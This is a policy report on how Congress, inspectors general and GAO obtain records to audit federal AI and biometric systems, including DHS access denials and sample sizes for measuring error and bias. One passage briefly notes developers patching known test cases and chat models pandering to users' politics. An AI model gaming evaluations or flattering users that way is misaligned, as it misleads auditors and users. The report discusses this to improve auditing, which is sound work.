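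For Mobile Fortify, a committee could start by requesting CBP's test reports, the match threshold and the logs of contested stops. If ICE has no logs, the committee could require an official to confirm that under oath. It would then know that the error rate is missing because nobody kept the records, and it could arrange for someone to measure the rate instead of continuing to ask ICE for it.

The Justice Department will still answer to President Trump, so criminal contempt is not much of a threat to an official who refuses to comply on his instructions. A lawsuit to force compliance could outlast the two-year Congress. Democrats will find it hard to change the law, because Trump can veto their bills and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

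Thompson's proposed *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* would limit Mobile Fortify to ports of entry and make DHS destroy any citizen's photo or fingerprint within 12 hours, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' fact sheet. Restricting it to ports of entry would greatly reduce the number of people at risk of a false match on the street. But the 12-hour deadline could also destroy the evidence an investigator needs to check a disputed scan. Congress could avoid this by letting a person who contests a match ask DHS to keep the image until someone has reviewed the case.

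Congress may have more leverage through ICE's funding. It could use a spending bill to bar ICE from spending money on Mobile Fortify until CBP has given the committees its error rates. Trump could veto that too, but he would have to reject the rest of the bill with it.

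## What happens when an agency or a vendor withholds data?

When an agency withholds data, auditors usually publish a late or incomplete report. Inspectors general and GAO have a strong legal right to agency records, but neither can quickly force an agency to hand them over. In March 2026 the DHS inspector general told Congress about 11 refusals by his department. In September GAO finished an 18-month audit of six agencies without the information it needed to answer its main questions.

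### What the law entitles auditors to see

Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives each inspector general "timely access to all records" and other material available to the agency about its programs. Another law can limit that right only if it expressly mentions inspectors general and restricts their access. An agency therefore can't refuse its own inspector general just because a general privacy or secrecy law covers the records.

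Under a further exception, in section 417 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of homeland security may stop an audit, block access to sensitive information or prevent a subpoena. The secretary must find this necessary to prevent the disclosure of such information, preserve national security or avoid significant harm to US interests, and must give the IG written reasons, which the IG then reports to Congress. The U.S. Code gives the Treasury secretary a similar power over that department's IG, and the energy secretary can withhold nuclear and intelligence information.

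An IG has few remedies if the agency refuses to hand over data. An IG can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena to a contractor, but must by law use other procedures with federal agencies. In practice, an IG complains to the head of the agency and then to Congress.

Under section 716 of title 31, GAO can sue an agency that withholds records. The Comptroller General first writes to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to respond. If the agency still withholds the records, the Comptroller General can report this to the president and Congress, and later sue. GAO cannot sue over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The president or the OMB director can also block a suit over internal deliberations or law enforcement files by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations.

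*Walker v. Cheney* tested GAO's power to sue. In 2002 David Walker, then Comptroller General, sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records showing whom his energy task force had met. A federal judge dismissed the case that December, and GAO did not appeal. The judge found that Walker lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. Walker had suffered no personal loss, and neither chamber of Congress nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorized the suit.

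Congress amended section 716 in 2017 to state that GAO may sue for the records it needs. This helps GAO argue that Congress has authorized its suits, but a judge could still decide that a statute alone does not create standing. GAO's position in 2002 was much like its position in many recent disputes, because senior members of the minority had requested the audit.

### The DHS inspector general's 11 denials

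On March 2, 2026, DHS inspector general Joseph Cuffari wrote to six committee leaders from both parties that DHS had "systematically obstructed the work" of his office over several months. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, attached a copy to a letter of his own. Cuffari listed 11 denials. Nine of them involved eight databases, one of which DHS blocked in two separate matters.

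| Records | Contents | What DHS did |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement Integrated Database (ICE) | Arrests, detentions and deportations | Ended about ten years of access in November 2025, at CBP's request |
| Integrated Decision Support (ICE) | Data needed for an audit of ICE | Refused access |
| BorderStat (CBP) | Border crossings and inspections | Refused direct access |
| TECS (CBP) | Border screening and admissions | Refused access |
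| Unified Immigration Portal (CBP) | CBP arrests, detentions and releases | Offered only predefined extracts |
| Secure Flight (TSA) | Screening of airline passengers | Provided extracts that auditors could not validate |
| CI2MS (DHS intelligence office) | Counterintelligence cases | Blocked a criminal investigation and an audit |
| Integrated Security Management System | Staff and contractors eligible for classified information | Ended investigators' standing access in September 2025 |
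| Two restricted intelligence programs | Intelligence owned by agencies outside DHS | Refused to give IG personnel the required briefing, though the owners had approved access |

Cuffari called the obstruction of one criminal investigation "particularly egregious". Another law enforcement agency had asked his office to join the case, which had national security implications. DHS would give his investigators access to CI2MS only if they revealed details to people who might be connected to the allegations. In July 2025 the department promised access if the director of national intelligence authorized it. Cuffari's office obtained that authorization in September, but DHS still refused.

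None of the 11 entries names an AI system, but an auditor investigating what happened after an AI system made a mistake would need several of these databases. If a face-matching app such as Mobile Fortify gives an officer the wrong name, the app's log may show the scan and the match, but any arrest or detention that followed would be recorded in a system such as the Enforcement Integrated Database. Cuffari's office lost access to that database less than three months before it announced its audit of biometric data in February 2026.

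### The department's reasons

On December 19, 2025, Cuffari had asked Kristi Noem, then the secretary, for help. James Percival, the DHS general counsel, replied on January 30. According to Cuffari, Percival wanted more justification for each request, based on "six distinct variables" that do not come from the Inspector General Act. Percival also raised the prospect of "fishing expeditions" and said the IG was seeking "continuous, unlimited, and real time access to all information systems". Noem later denied blocking the IG's investigations and said he wanted "unfettered access to every single thing in the department".

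DHS has a legitimate interest in limiting who can search these systems, because each additional account is another way for information about informants, travelers or counterintelligence cases to leak. The complaint about fishing also has some basis. Cuffari's office wanted access to the Unified Immigration Portal for general risk assessments and "real-time analytics", without tying the request to a particular audit. Cuffari denied that he had asked for unlimited access to every system, but he wanted standing access to some of them.

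Cuffari has the stronger legal argument. The statute covers records about any program that an IG oversees, so he doesn't need to suspect a particular fault before looking. Cuffari wrote that Percival did not cite a law that expressly limits the IG's access, and that Noem had not invoked her power under section 417. His list also gives the number of a specific audit, inspection or investigation for most of the denials. DHS could have addressed the risk of leaks by giving auditors read-only accounts and logging their searches.

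The department considered using section 417. Noem asked for a list of all the IG's pending work, including criminal investigations, to decide whether to stop any of it. The Office of Senator Duckworth (2026) called the request an "invasive fishing expedition" and said no DHS secretary had ever used section 417. Using it would have required Noem to give Congress her reasons in writing, which DHS avoided by refusing access without invoking the section.

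### What an extract can hide

DHS did offer some data as extracts, which are files the agency selects and hands over. An extract can mislead auditors even if every record in it is genuine.

Suppose an agency's face-matching database holds 10,000 scans, and 100 of them returned the wrong name. In 80 of those cases, an officer noticed the mistake and marked the record "void". An analyst preparing a file for the auditors leaves out the voided records because they look like clutter. The auditors receive 9,920 scans, of which 20 are wrong. They check every scan against the person's documents without error and report an error rate of 0.2 percent, when the true rate is 1 percent.

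The analyst did not mean to hide anything, and the auditors would find nothing suspicious in the file. With direct access, they could have counted all the records by status and found the 80 voided ones. They would also have learned that officers catch most of the mistakes, which is to the agency's credit.

Auditors without permanent access to a database can make an extract more reliable by writing the query themselves, watching the agency run it and comparing its record count with the database total. But they need some view of the full database to do this. Cuffari's auditors could not validate the Secure Flight extracts, so they had no good way to tell whether TSA had left anything out.

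Even direct access shows auditors only what the agency recorded. If officers never noted that a match was wrong, auditors would still have to find the error by checking a sample of matches.

### What has happened since the letter

Markwayne Mullin replaced Noem as secretary in March 2026. Neither DHS nor Cuffari appears to have announced that the IG has regained database access. On March 25, Democratic senators Welch and Blumenthal (2026) asked Cuffari how the lack of cooperation might be affecting any inquiry into Noem's no-bid advertising contracts. In August, Newhouse (2026) reported in *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* that the IG had identified another investigation slowed by a policy from Noem's time.

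The department's relations with Congress had not improved much by the elections. In a November 4 letter from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, accused DHS of "repeated refusal to cooperate" with requests. He renewed every request from the previous two years, set a deadline of December 2 and demanded written assurance that DHS would not destroy or alter its records. That assurance is important for AI because the committee can subpoena logs in January only if DHS has not already deleted them.

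Disputes between DHS and its inspector general predate this administration. In August 2024, two Republican members of Congress wrote to then-Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas about DHS's failure to resolve access problems that Cuffari had repeatedly reported (Grassley and Loudermilk, 2024). The withdrawal of access that an office had used for a decade is more serious.

### GAO's audit without answers

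GAO had similar trouble when it audited the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. DOGE placed teams inside agencies, and GAO wanted to know which computer systems the teams could use and whether they had followed security rules. For *DOGE* (2026), GAO audited six agencies from March 2025 to September 2026. Four reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but GAO could not determine the level of access, so it could not tell whether team members could only read personal data or also change it.

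VA and the Small Business Administration did not respond to GAO's requests. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) provided some information about access but none about security controls. Its general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit for a committee's ranking member (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*). The other three agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information.

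NOAA's argument is weak because GAO can start an evaluation without a request from Congress. Concern about sensitive information is more reasonable, but GAO must protect what it receives as strictly as the agency does. GAO also told Congress that it had routinely obtained this kind of information in earlier cybersecurity audits, including from the same agencies.

GAO's related work suggests what the missing records could have shown. In April 2026, GAO reported that a DOGE team had broad access to three Treasury payment systems and that one member had failed to secure information properly. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that the team had used the systems GAO asked about during the period under review. Records can reveal an agency's failures or help clear it, and the six agencies gave up the chance to be cleared when they withheld theirs.

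GAO has also had trouble getting information for audits unrelated to DOGE. According to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026), GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had met "significant access issues", and named OMB, the Education and Commerce departments, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration as particularly uncooperative. OMB's inclusion is a problem for AI oversight because OMB writes the rules for agencies' AI and receives their waivers. In a study of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, GAO's analysts had to rely on court filings, official notices and press releases.

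Public sources can help answer some questions. In another audit, GAO asked the White House and 25 agencies about DOGE personnel. Nine agencies described about 60 people, and GAO identified nearly 150 more from public information and court filings, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*. This method would not work for finding an AI system's error rate, because the necessary records are almost never public.

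GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". She also said that GAO does not count how many audits run into problems. The Biden administration's Education Department also delayed giving GAO information, which GAO received after members of Congress intervened. GAO's leaders have advised staff to consider narrowing their requests to reluctant agencies and to involve supervisors or Congress when deadlines pass.

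Narrowing a data request is often sensible, but it can leave an AI audit with the least useful evidence. An agency may provide its policy on testing but resist providing the test results. If the auditors settle for the policy, they can still publish a compliance finding, and readers may not realize that the auditors had hoped to measure performance. GAO's DOGE report is better here because it names the agencies and lists what they withheld.

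The objection to requests from ranking members will be much weaker in January 2027, when Democratic chairs can make the requests for their committees. A committee could also authorize GAO to sue, which would address one of the weaknesses in Walker's case.

### Classified test results

Auditors sometimes get the data and then cannot share what they learned. Cuffari's office sent undercover testers through airport checkpoints with simulated weapons or explosives, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The testers found serious vulnerabilities and questioned whether TSA's equipment could detect threats in footwear well enough to support its 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on.

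DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people Noem had chosen: three members of Congress, two employees of the IG's office, seven DHS employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. TSA's leaders were not among them, so the people responsible for fixing the problem could not discuss it with the auditors. Cuffari asked Noem to lift the restriction, which dated from September 18, 2025, but she did not.

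The IG issued the final report on November 1, 2025. DHS had 90 days to state whether it agreed and what it would do. By March 2026 it had sent no response. Noem had testified under oath that the department had carried out all of the recommendations, but Cuffari wrote on March 4 that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this.

The government has good reason to keep some of these results from the public, because a list of weapons that got through would help an attacker. But that doesn't justify hiding them from TSA's own leaders. The limit also left most of the members of Congress who oversee TSA unable to question Noem's testimony.

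TSA's use of facial recognition, which compares a traveler's face with the photo on an identity document, has had a similar audit. A group of senators asked for a review in November 2024, and DHS OIG (2025) replied in January 2025 that it had passed their concerns to its program offices. The IG published a summary of an audit in September 2026, 22 months after the senators' request. The summary reported a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' privacy, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The detailed findings are classified.

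The fullest public account is *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), a post on the openly opinionated blog Bureaucracy Times. According to the post, the IG covertly tested whether the technology catches fake identity documents and people of interest to the authorities. The tests led to three findings and six recommendations, one of which TSA rejected. The IG did not publish how often the technology or the officers using it failed.

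The public part of the audit covered data handling. TSA's routine deletion of passenger data worked properly, but its vendor could extract images of passports and driver's licenses while fixing or upgrading the checkpoint units. According to Bureaucracy Times, TSA had no policy on these extractions, no log of when data left the system and no way to confirm that the vendor had deleted it. TSA accepted all three recommendations on the problem, though one was still unresolved when the summary came out.

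Both TSA audits included the direct testing that most reviews of federal AI lack, but they also show why test results for security systems may be withheld. An IG can usually safely publish a finding that a policy is missing, but publishing a measured failure rate may help someone beat the system. The public record will therefore contain more compliance findings than performance findings, even when an IG has made both.

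Congress can get around much of this problem, since members can read classified reports in secure rooms and committees can hire staff with clearances. An IG could also publish whether a system met its required error rate without describing how the testers fooled it. Reporting that a system failed might still encourage an attacker, so the IG may have to wait to publish the result until the agency has fixed the fault.

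### Models that a vendor holds

An IG's right of access covers material "available to" the agency, which leaves a gap when the agency buys AI as a service. If the vendor keeps the model on its own computers and never shares its test results with the agency, the IG can read all of the agency's files and still learn little about how the model works.

The IG can then subpoena the vendor. Courts have upheld IG subpoenas even when the IG was cooperating with criminal prosecutors, according to a document published by PEER, a group that supports public employees who report wrongdoing. GAO has less power over companies. It can subpoena a company's records only if a law or an agreement already gives it access to them, so GAO's access may depend on the agency's contract with the vendor.

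A subpoena works best for records the vendor already has, such as test reports, customer complaints and a history of changes to the model. The vendor may object that these contain trade secrets. An IG can answer that federal employees face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authorization, but a determined vendor can still make the IG go to court.

Auditors do not always need the vendor's cooperation to test a system. VA's inspectors, for example, could already use Copilot Chat. Black-box access (sending a system inputs and reading its outputs) is enough to measure many kinds of error. White-box access, which includes the model's internals, could help explain why a model fails, but it is of little use to an office without people who can analyze a model.

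Past mistakes are harder to investigate from outside. Suppose a chat tool added a nonexistent allergy to a veteran's note in 2025, and the vendor has since updated the model. An inspector who enters the same prompt in 2026 may get an accurate note, but that doesn't show that the 2025 note was accurate. The inspector would need the original prompt and output, and ideally the old version of the model. The vendor may be the only one that kept them, and it may not have been required to.

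An agency can also be unable to answer because another agency runs the software, as with ICE and Mobile Fortify. An IG for the whole department can question both agencies, but if the vendor has the test results, the IG still needs the vendor to provide them.

### The removal of inspectors general

An inspector general also has to be willing to press the agency for its records. On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". President Trump called such removals common. The Inspector General Act lets a president remove an inspector general but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither.

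Eight of the dismissed officials sued. The Justice Department argued that the president's constitutional power over executive officers allowed the removals. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Trump had broken the law. She did not reinstate the eight, because he could have given the required notice and lawfully removed them again 30 days later. The notice rule may discourage a president who wants to avoid a public argument, but otherwise it offers little protection.

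Trump has removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined, according to *Undoing Accountability*, a report by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the removals. At VA, he replaced the dismissed IG with Cheryl Mason, who had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, found that the IGs of cabinet departments issued 15 percent fewer audits in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024, and that their investigative reports fell by a quarter.

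The removals probably explain only part of that decline, because the same six months included the long government shutdown that interrupted VA OIG's review of chat tools. The number of audits is also a poor measure of their quality, since one test of a widely used AI system could be more useful to Congress than several reviews of paperwork.

The January 2025 dismissals included the IGs for VA, the Agriculture Department and the Small Business Administration, but all three offices still published critical reviews of their agencies' use of AI in 2026. VA OIG reported under Mason that the department could not trace AI-written notes. These reports are good evidence that the offices still work, but they cannot show which audits a more cautious inspector general decided not to start.

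## What does it take to measure error and bias in a deployed system?

Even with every record an agency holds, an auditor can't calculate an error rate without a definition of error, true answers to compare with the system's outputs, a fair sample of those outputs, and knowledge of which version of the system produced them. To measure bias, the auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. VA does not label its AI-assisted notes, so nobody can draw a sample of them. DHS came much closer to meeting these requirements when it tested airport face recognition on volunteers in 2023 and 2024, but an auditor can learn little from those tests about what happens when an officer scans a stranger on the street.

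### What a performance finding needs

To measure error, an auditor has to decide which mistakes count and what unit to count them in. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied medical notes that AI had written from transcripts of visits. VA's inspector general cited the paper's error rates. The researchers counted a sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and as a major one if it could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They found 84 major hallucinations in 12,999 sentences, or 0.65 percent. But the sentences came from only 450 notes, so as many as 19 percent of the notes could have contained one. Both figures are correct, but a committee would probably react very differently to them.

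Two doctors established the true answers by comparing every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors also looked for relevant statements in the transcript that the AI had left out, and judged 286 of these omissions to be major. Omissions made up more than three-quarters of the major errors, and a reviewer cannot reliably find them by reading only the finished note. An auditor at VA would also need a recording or transcript of each visit, which the department may not have kept.

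A fair sample gives every output a known chance of selection. An auditor who checked only the notes that led to complaints would make the tool look worse than it is, while checking only outputs from enthusiastic users might make it look better. An extract that the agency selects can mislead in either direction, so the auditor needs a complete list of outputs to sample from.

Finally, an error rate applies to the version of the system that produced the errors. Asgari and colleagues measured their rates on a GPT-4 model from June 2023, with its settings fixed so that the same prompt would give much the same note each time.

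### What each kind of access can reveal

Auditors rarely get all of this from one source. The main kinds of access have different strengths.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Test reports, training data, code, design decisions | What the developer aimed for, tested and knew; likely causes of faults | How the system behaves now, unless the tests are recent and sound |
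| Logs | Past inputs, outputs, versions and staff decisions | What happened in real use, and how often staff rejected an output | The true answers, unless someone adds them |
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Error rates on test cases; changes in output when one detail changes | Past outputs; rare failures that the test cases do not trigger |
| White-box | The model's internal numbers and calculations, and the ability to retrain it | Hidden weaknesses and some causes of faults | How staff use the outputs |

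*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss important faults. Auditors can try only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs, so their results depend on which ones they choose. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would change the model's output, and use this to search for inputs that make it fail.

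Casper and colleagues give the example of a chat model that may pander to its users' politics. Auditors with black-box access can pose as liberals and conservatives and compare the answers, but if they find no difference, they may have asked the wrong questions. Auditors with white-box access can check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish the two kinds of user. If not, they have stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

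*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works on any type of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. AI systems also suit this kind of testing because auditors can query them repeatedly. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

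Auditors can run a set of test cases with queries alone, even by Casper and colleagues' own classification, and such tests would answer most of the questions Congress has asked about error. If the cases resemble real use, seeing the model's internals would not make the count of errors more accurate. Auditors could also test for some kinds of bias by giving VA GPT the same transcript twice, changing only the patient's stated race, and comparing the notes over many such pairs. White-box access becomes more valuable when a single rare failure could be disastrous.

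Testing only the model can miss faults in the system around it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 works on audits that examine how AI interacts with other components and its surroundings. It cites a finding that more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI target the model, while 3 percent target the full system. The field is also young, and about two-thirds of the works proposed or described an audit method without applying an existing one. In Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app, a wrong identification could come from the matching software, a dark photograph, a mislabeled image in a government database or an officer who ignores a warning. Testing the software on clear photographs would catch only faults in the matching software.

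Logs are the best evidence of how a system's parts worked together on a given day, but an auditor cannot create them afterward. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists poor documentation and a lack of effective logging among the main organizational obstacles to AI audits. Developers often see documentation as optional and time-consuming, especially when they work on several projects at once.

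### How many notes would a reviewer have to read?

The rounded figures VA OIG quoted from the Asgari study imply a major hallucination in about 0.66 percent of sentences (44 percent of 1.5 percent), slightly above the 0.65 percent from the exact counts. Suppose VA's tools had the same rate, and a reviewer checked sentences picked at random from all the notes written with the tools' help.

The chance that one sentence is free of a major hallucination is 0.9934, so the chance that *n* sentences are all free of one is 0.9934 to the power *n*. For 100 sentences this is 52 percent, so a reviewer who checked 100 sentences and found no major hallucinations would have learned very little. The reviewer would need to check about 450 sentences for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

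One hallucination proves that the problem exists, but it is a poor basis for a rate. The usual formula for the sample size needed to estimate a rate *p* within a margin *d*, with 95 percent confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

With *p* at 0.0066 and *d* at 0.002, *n* is about 6,300 sentences. The reviewer could report a rate of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 percent, precise enough to distinguish VA's tools from a product with twice as many major errors.

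Both calculations assume that each sentence is independent of the others, but a confusing transcript or a badly written prompt can spoil several sentences in one note. The notes in the study had about 29 sentences each, so 450 sentences would fill only 16 notes. If the 84 major hallucinations had come three to a note, they would have affected 28 of the 450 notes. A reviewer would then need to read about 47 notes, or nearly 1,400 sentences, for the same 95 percent chance of finding one.

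Clustering also raises the number of sentences needed to estimate the error rate. Statisticians multiply the sample size by a "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of sentences per note and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same note go together. If ρ is 0, the sentences are independent, and if it is 1, each note is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With 29 sentences per note and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 2.4, so the reviewer would need about 15,100 sentences, or 520 notes instead of about 220. A small pilot sample of VA's own notes would give a better figure for ρ.

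Major hallucinations in the study were clustered in particular set-ups. Asgari and colleagues produced 25 notes with each of 18 set-ups, most of which varied the prompt or the steps for producing a note. The set-up that had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note produced 25 major hallucinations, nearly 30 percent of the total for all 18. One of the best prompts produced only one. VA's clinicians write their own prompts, so 520 notes from five enthusiastic users would be far less informative than 520 from a hundred ordinary ones.

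This variation gives VA a strong reason to measure its own rate. The study by Asgari and colleagues used mock consultations, and its authors worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. The 1.47 percent hallucination rate they found is also unusually low. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI-written medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47 to 61.6 percent for earlier work. Newer models may well do better than the ones in those studies, but VA has no measurements showing that they do.

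The work would be tedious but manageable. If a doctor took 15 minutes to check a note against its transcript, two doctors could each read 520 notes in a combined 260 hours, or six and a half weeks of full-time work for one person, plus time to settle disagreements. The auditors should also include some notes that clinicians wrote without AI. Otherwise, Congress could learn that VA's tools make mistakes but not whether veterans would be better off without them. In the study, the doctors' own notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions.

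### Telling two groups apart

Measuring bias takes larger samples than measuring error because the auditor has to estimate two error rates and show that the difference between them is not due to chance. Suppose a face-matching system wrongly matches two different people in 0.1 percent of comparisons for one group and 0.3 percent for another. An auditor who made 1,000 comparisons per group would expect one false match in the first group and three in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

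To reliably tell a false match rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.3 percent, the auditor needs about 7,800 comparisons in each group, and she should expect about 8 false matches in one group and 23 in the other. This sample size is based on two common standards. The test would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time if the groups had the same rate (the significance level), and it would detect a true difference between these two rates 80 percent of the time (the power).

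The auditor must also know the true identity of everyone in the test, since otherwise she cannot tell a false match from a correct one. ICE's own scans are a poor source for this, because officers often use the app when they do not know who someone is. Reusing the same faces can mislead because it creates the same clustering problem as in the medical notes. Pairing 126 people with one another gives 7,875 comparisons, but one person with an ordinary-looking face might account for most of the false matches.

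### Racial disparity in tax audits

The IRS has millions of audit records but does not know taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues found a way to measure racial disparities in audits without that information. The July 2024 manuscript describes the method in detail.

Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighborhood. About 12 percent of Americans are Black, so the odds that a randomly chosen taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common, and living in that neighborhood four times as common. Multiplying the odds by 2, 3 and 4 gives a probability of about 77 percent. The method assumes that the three clues are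 independent among people of the same race. The researchers acknowledged that this is probably false, but they got similar results using neighborhood alone.

They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method splits each taxpayer between the groups, so the taxpayer in the example counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the gap because some audits of Black taxpayers are counted in the other group's total. The other method fits a straight line to show how the audit rate rises with the probability of being Black, and it tends to overstate the gap. One reason may be that people with distinctively Black names have lower incomes on average, and lower incomes can lead to more audits.

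To check that the true gap lay between the two estimates, the researchers matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter registrations, which record race. The matched data supported both expectations.

Their main analysis covered about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. About half a percent of the whole population was audited. The rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else, which made them 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited. The researchers found similar gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

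Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than other people, but these two differences explained only about a fifth of the gap. The IRS was 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to audit Black claimants as other claimants. It was also more likely to audit Black claimants than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

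The main cause was the choice of what the selection software should look for. The IRS's main program for auditing these claims uses rules and risk scores to find people who claim too much in refundable credits. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the complicated rules on which children a taxpayer can claim, so a search for excess credits selects more of them. The claimants who underreported the most tax had often hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black. A system that ranks returns by excess credits gives them lower priority, because much of the tax they owe is unrelated to the credit.

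To test this explanation, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Ordinary audits cover only the people the IRS chose to examine, so they can't show what a different selection method would have found. In the researchers' simulations, a system that looked for the most underreported tax from any source would have found more of it and audited Black EITC claimants at a lower rate than other claimants.

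The IRS has a practical reason for its choice, since each audit under that alternative would cost more. The average audit of an EITC recipient takes about five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, while audits of business income are more complicated. But the choice is a policy decision, and an auditor who checked only the software's accuracy could miss it. The software could be good at finding excess credits, with a low no-change rate, and still produce the disparity.

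The researchers got their data by working with the government. One of the eight authors was at the IRS and another was at the Treasury Department. Treasury economists handled the steps that required names and addresses and passed anonymized results to the rest of the team. The IRS also shared information about how it selects returns, but its policy limited what the team could publish. The Treasury Department reviewed the results for confidential information before release.

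This was enough to measure the gap convincingly but less useful for explaining it, because confidentiality rules kept the researchers from exploring the real selection model's details in their paper. They found signs that the model's design widened the gap, perhaps because its data on child custody and parenthood were less predictive for Black taxpayers, but they called this evidence "suggestive". Auditors from TIGTA or GAO have a legal right to much of the same data and could examine the real model.

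In response to the findings, first released as a working paper in 2023, congressional leaders called for a closer examination of race in IRS enforcement (Kamath, Ng and Shanthikumar, 2024). Daniel Werfel, the IRS commissioner, acknowledged the likely disparity in May 2023. That September he wrote to the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other refundable credits. GAO's later audit of AI at the IRS did not measure racial disparity. To learn whether the disparity has narrowed, someone would have to repeat the study on returns filed after the change.

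### DHS's tests of face recognition

DHS had an easier task than the tax researchers because it could recruit people and ask their race. A September 2023 directive required the department to test its face recognition for accuracy and bias, and DHS published results for eight uses on January 17, 2025. It tested the most significant ones at its Maryland Test Facility, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*.

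One of these was TSA's face-matching unit for airport checkpoints. DHS tested it on more than 1,600 volunteers, and both the camera and the matching software worked more than 99 percent of the time, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). Black volunteers had the lowest matching rate, at 98 percent. DHS reported that the results did not vary significantly by race, skin tone, age or gender.

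A test can find no statistically significant difference between groups simply because it included too few people. A group with a 98 percent success rate has twice the failure rate of one with 99 percent, but an auditor would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. In DHS's tests of CBP's systems, success rates differed between groups by up to 3 percentage points. Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* reports that DHS said it had designed the tests to detect only differences of 5 points or more. Such tests might well miss a sixfold difference in failure rates, such as 3 percent in one group and 0.5 percent in another.

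The tests did find one large disparity. A prototype for members of TSA PreCheck, a program for faster screening, used software to confirm that a photo contained a face before trying to match it. That step worked between 88 and 97 percent of the time, depending on skin tone, race, gender and age. The matching software worked well, so testing it alone would have missed the problem. In response, TSA added a manual photo step that takes two or three seconds and planned to evaluate new software.

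### Do the test conditions match the field?

Checkpoint conditions are fairly similar to laboratory conditions because the traveler stands still in front of a fixed indoor camera and the software compares one face with one photo. Laboratory results are therefore a reasonable guide to how often the unit will recognize an honest traveler, although real passengers may have older identity photos or be more hurried than the volunteers.

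TSA and DHS have also done limited field tests. The checkpoint units normally delete photos after a match, but TSA can change the settings to log data for testing. Such a log would help to measure how often the machine fails to recognize an honest traveler, because an officer then checks the document and can record what went wrong. If the machine accepts an impostor, though, probably nobody notices, and the log shows an ordinary match. Measuring that mistake requires testers who carry other people's documents, and the inspector general's covert tests at checkpoints may have come closest to that.

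The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal agency that reviews how counterterrorism programs affect civil liberties, opened a project on aviation biometrics in 2019, and its staff published a report on TSA's face recognition in May 2025. By early 2025, TSA had more than 2,100 face recognition units at over 250 airports, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. At that scale, even a 1 percent failure rate would affect many people, 10,000 for every million travelers.

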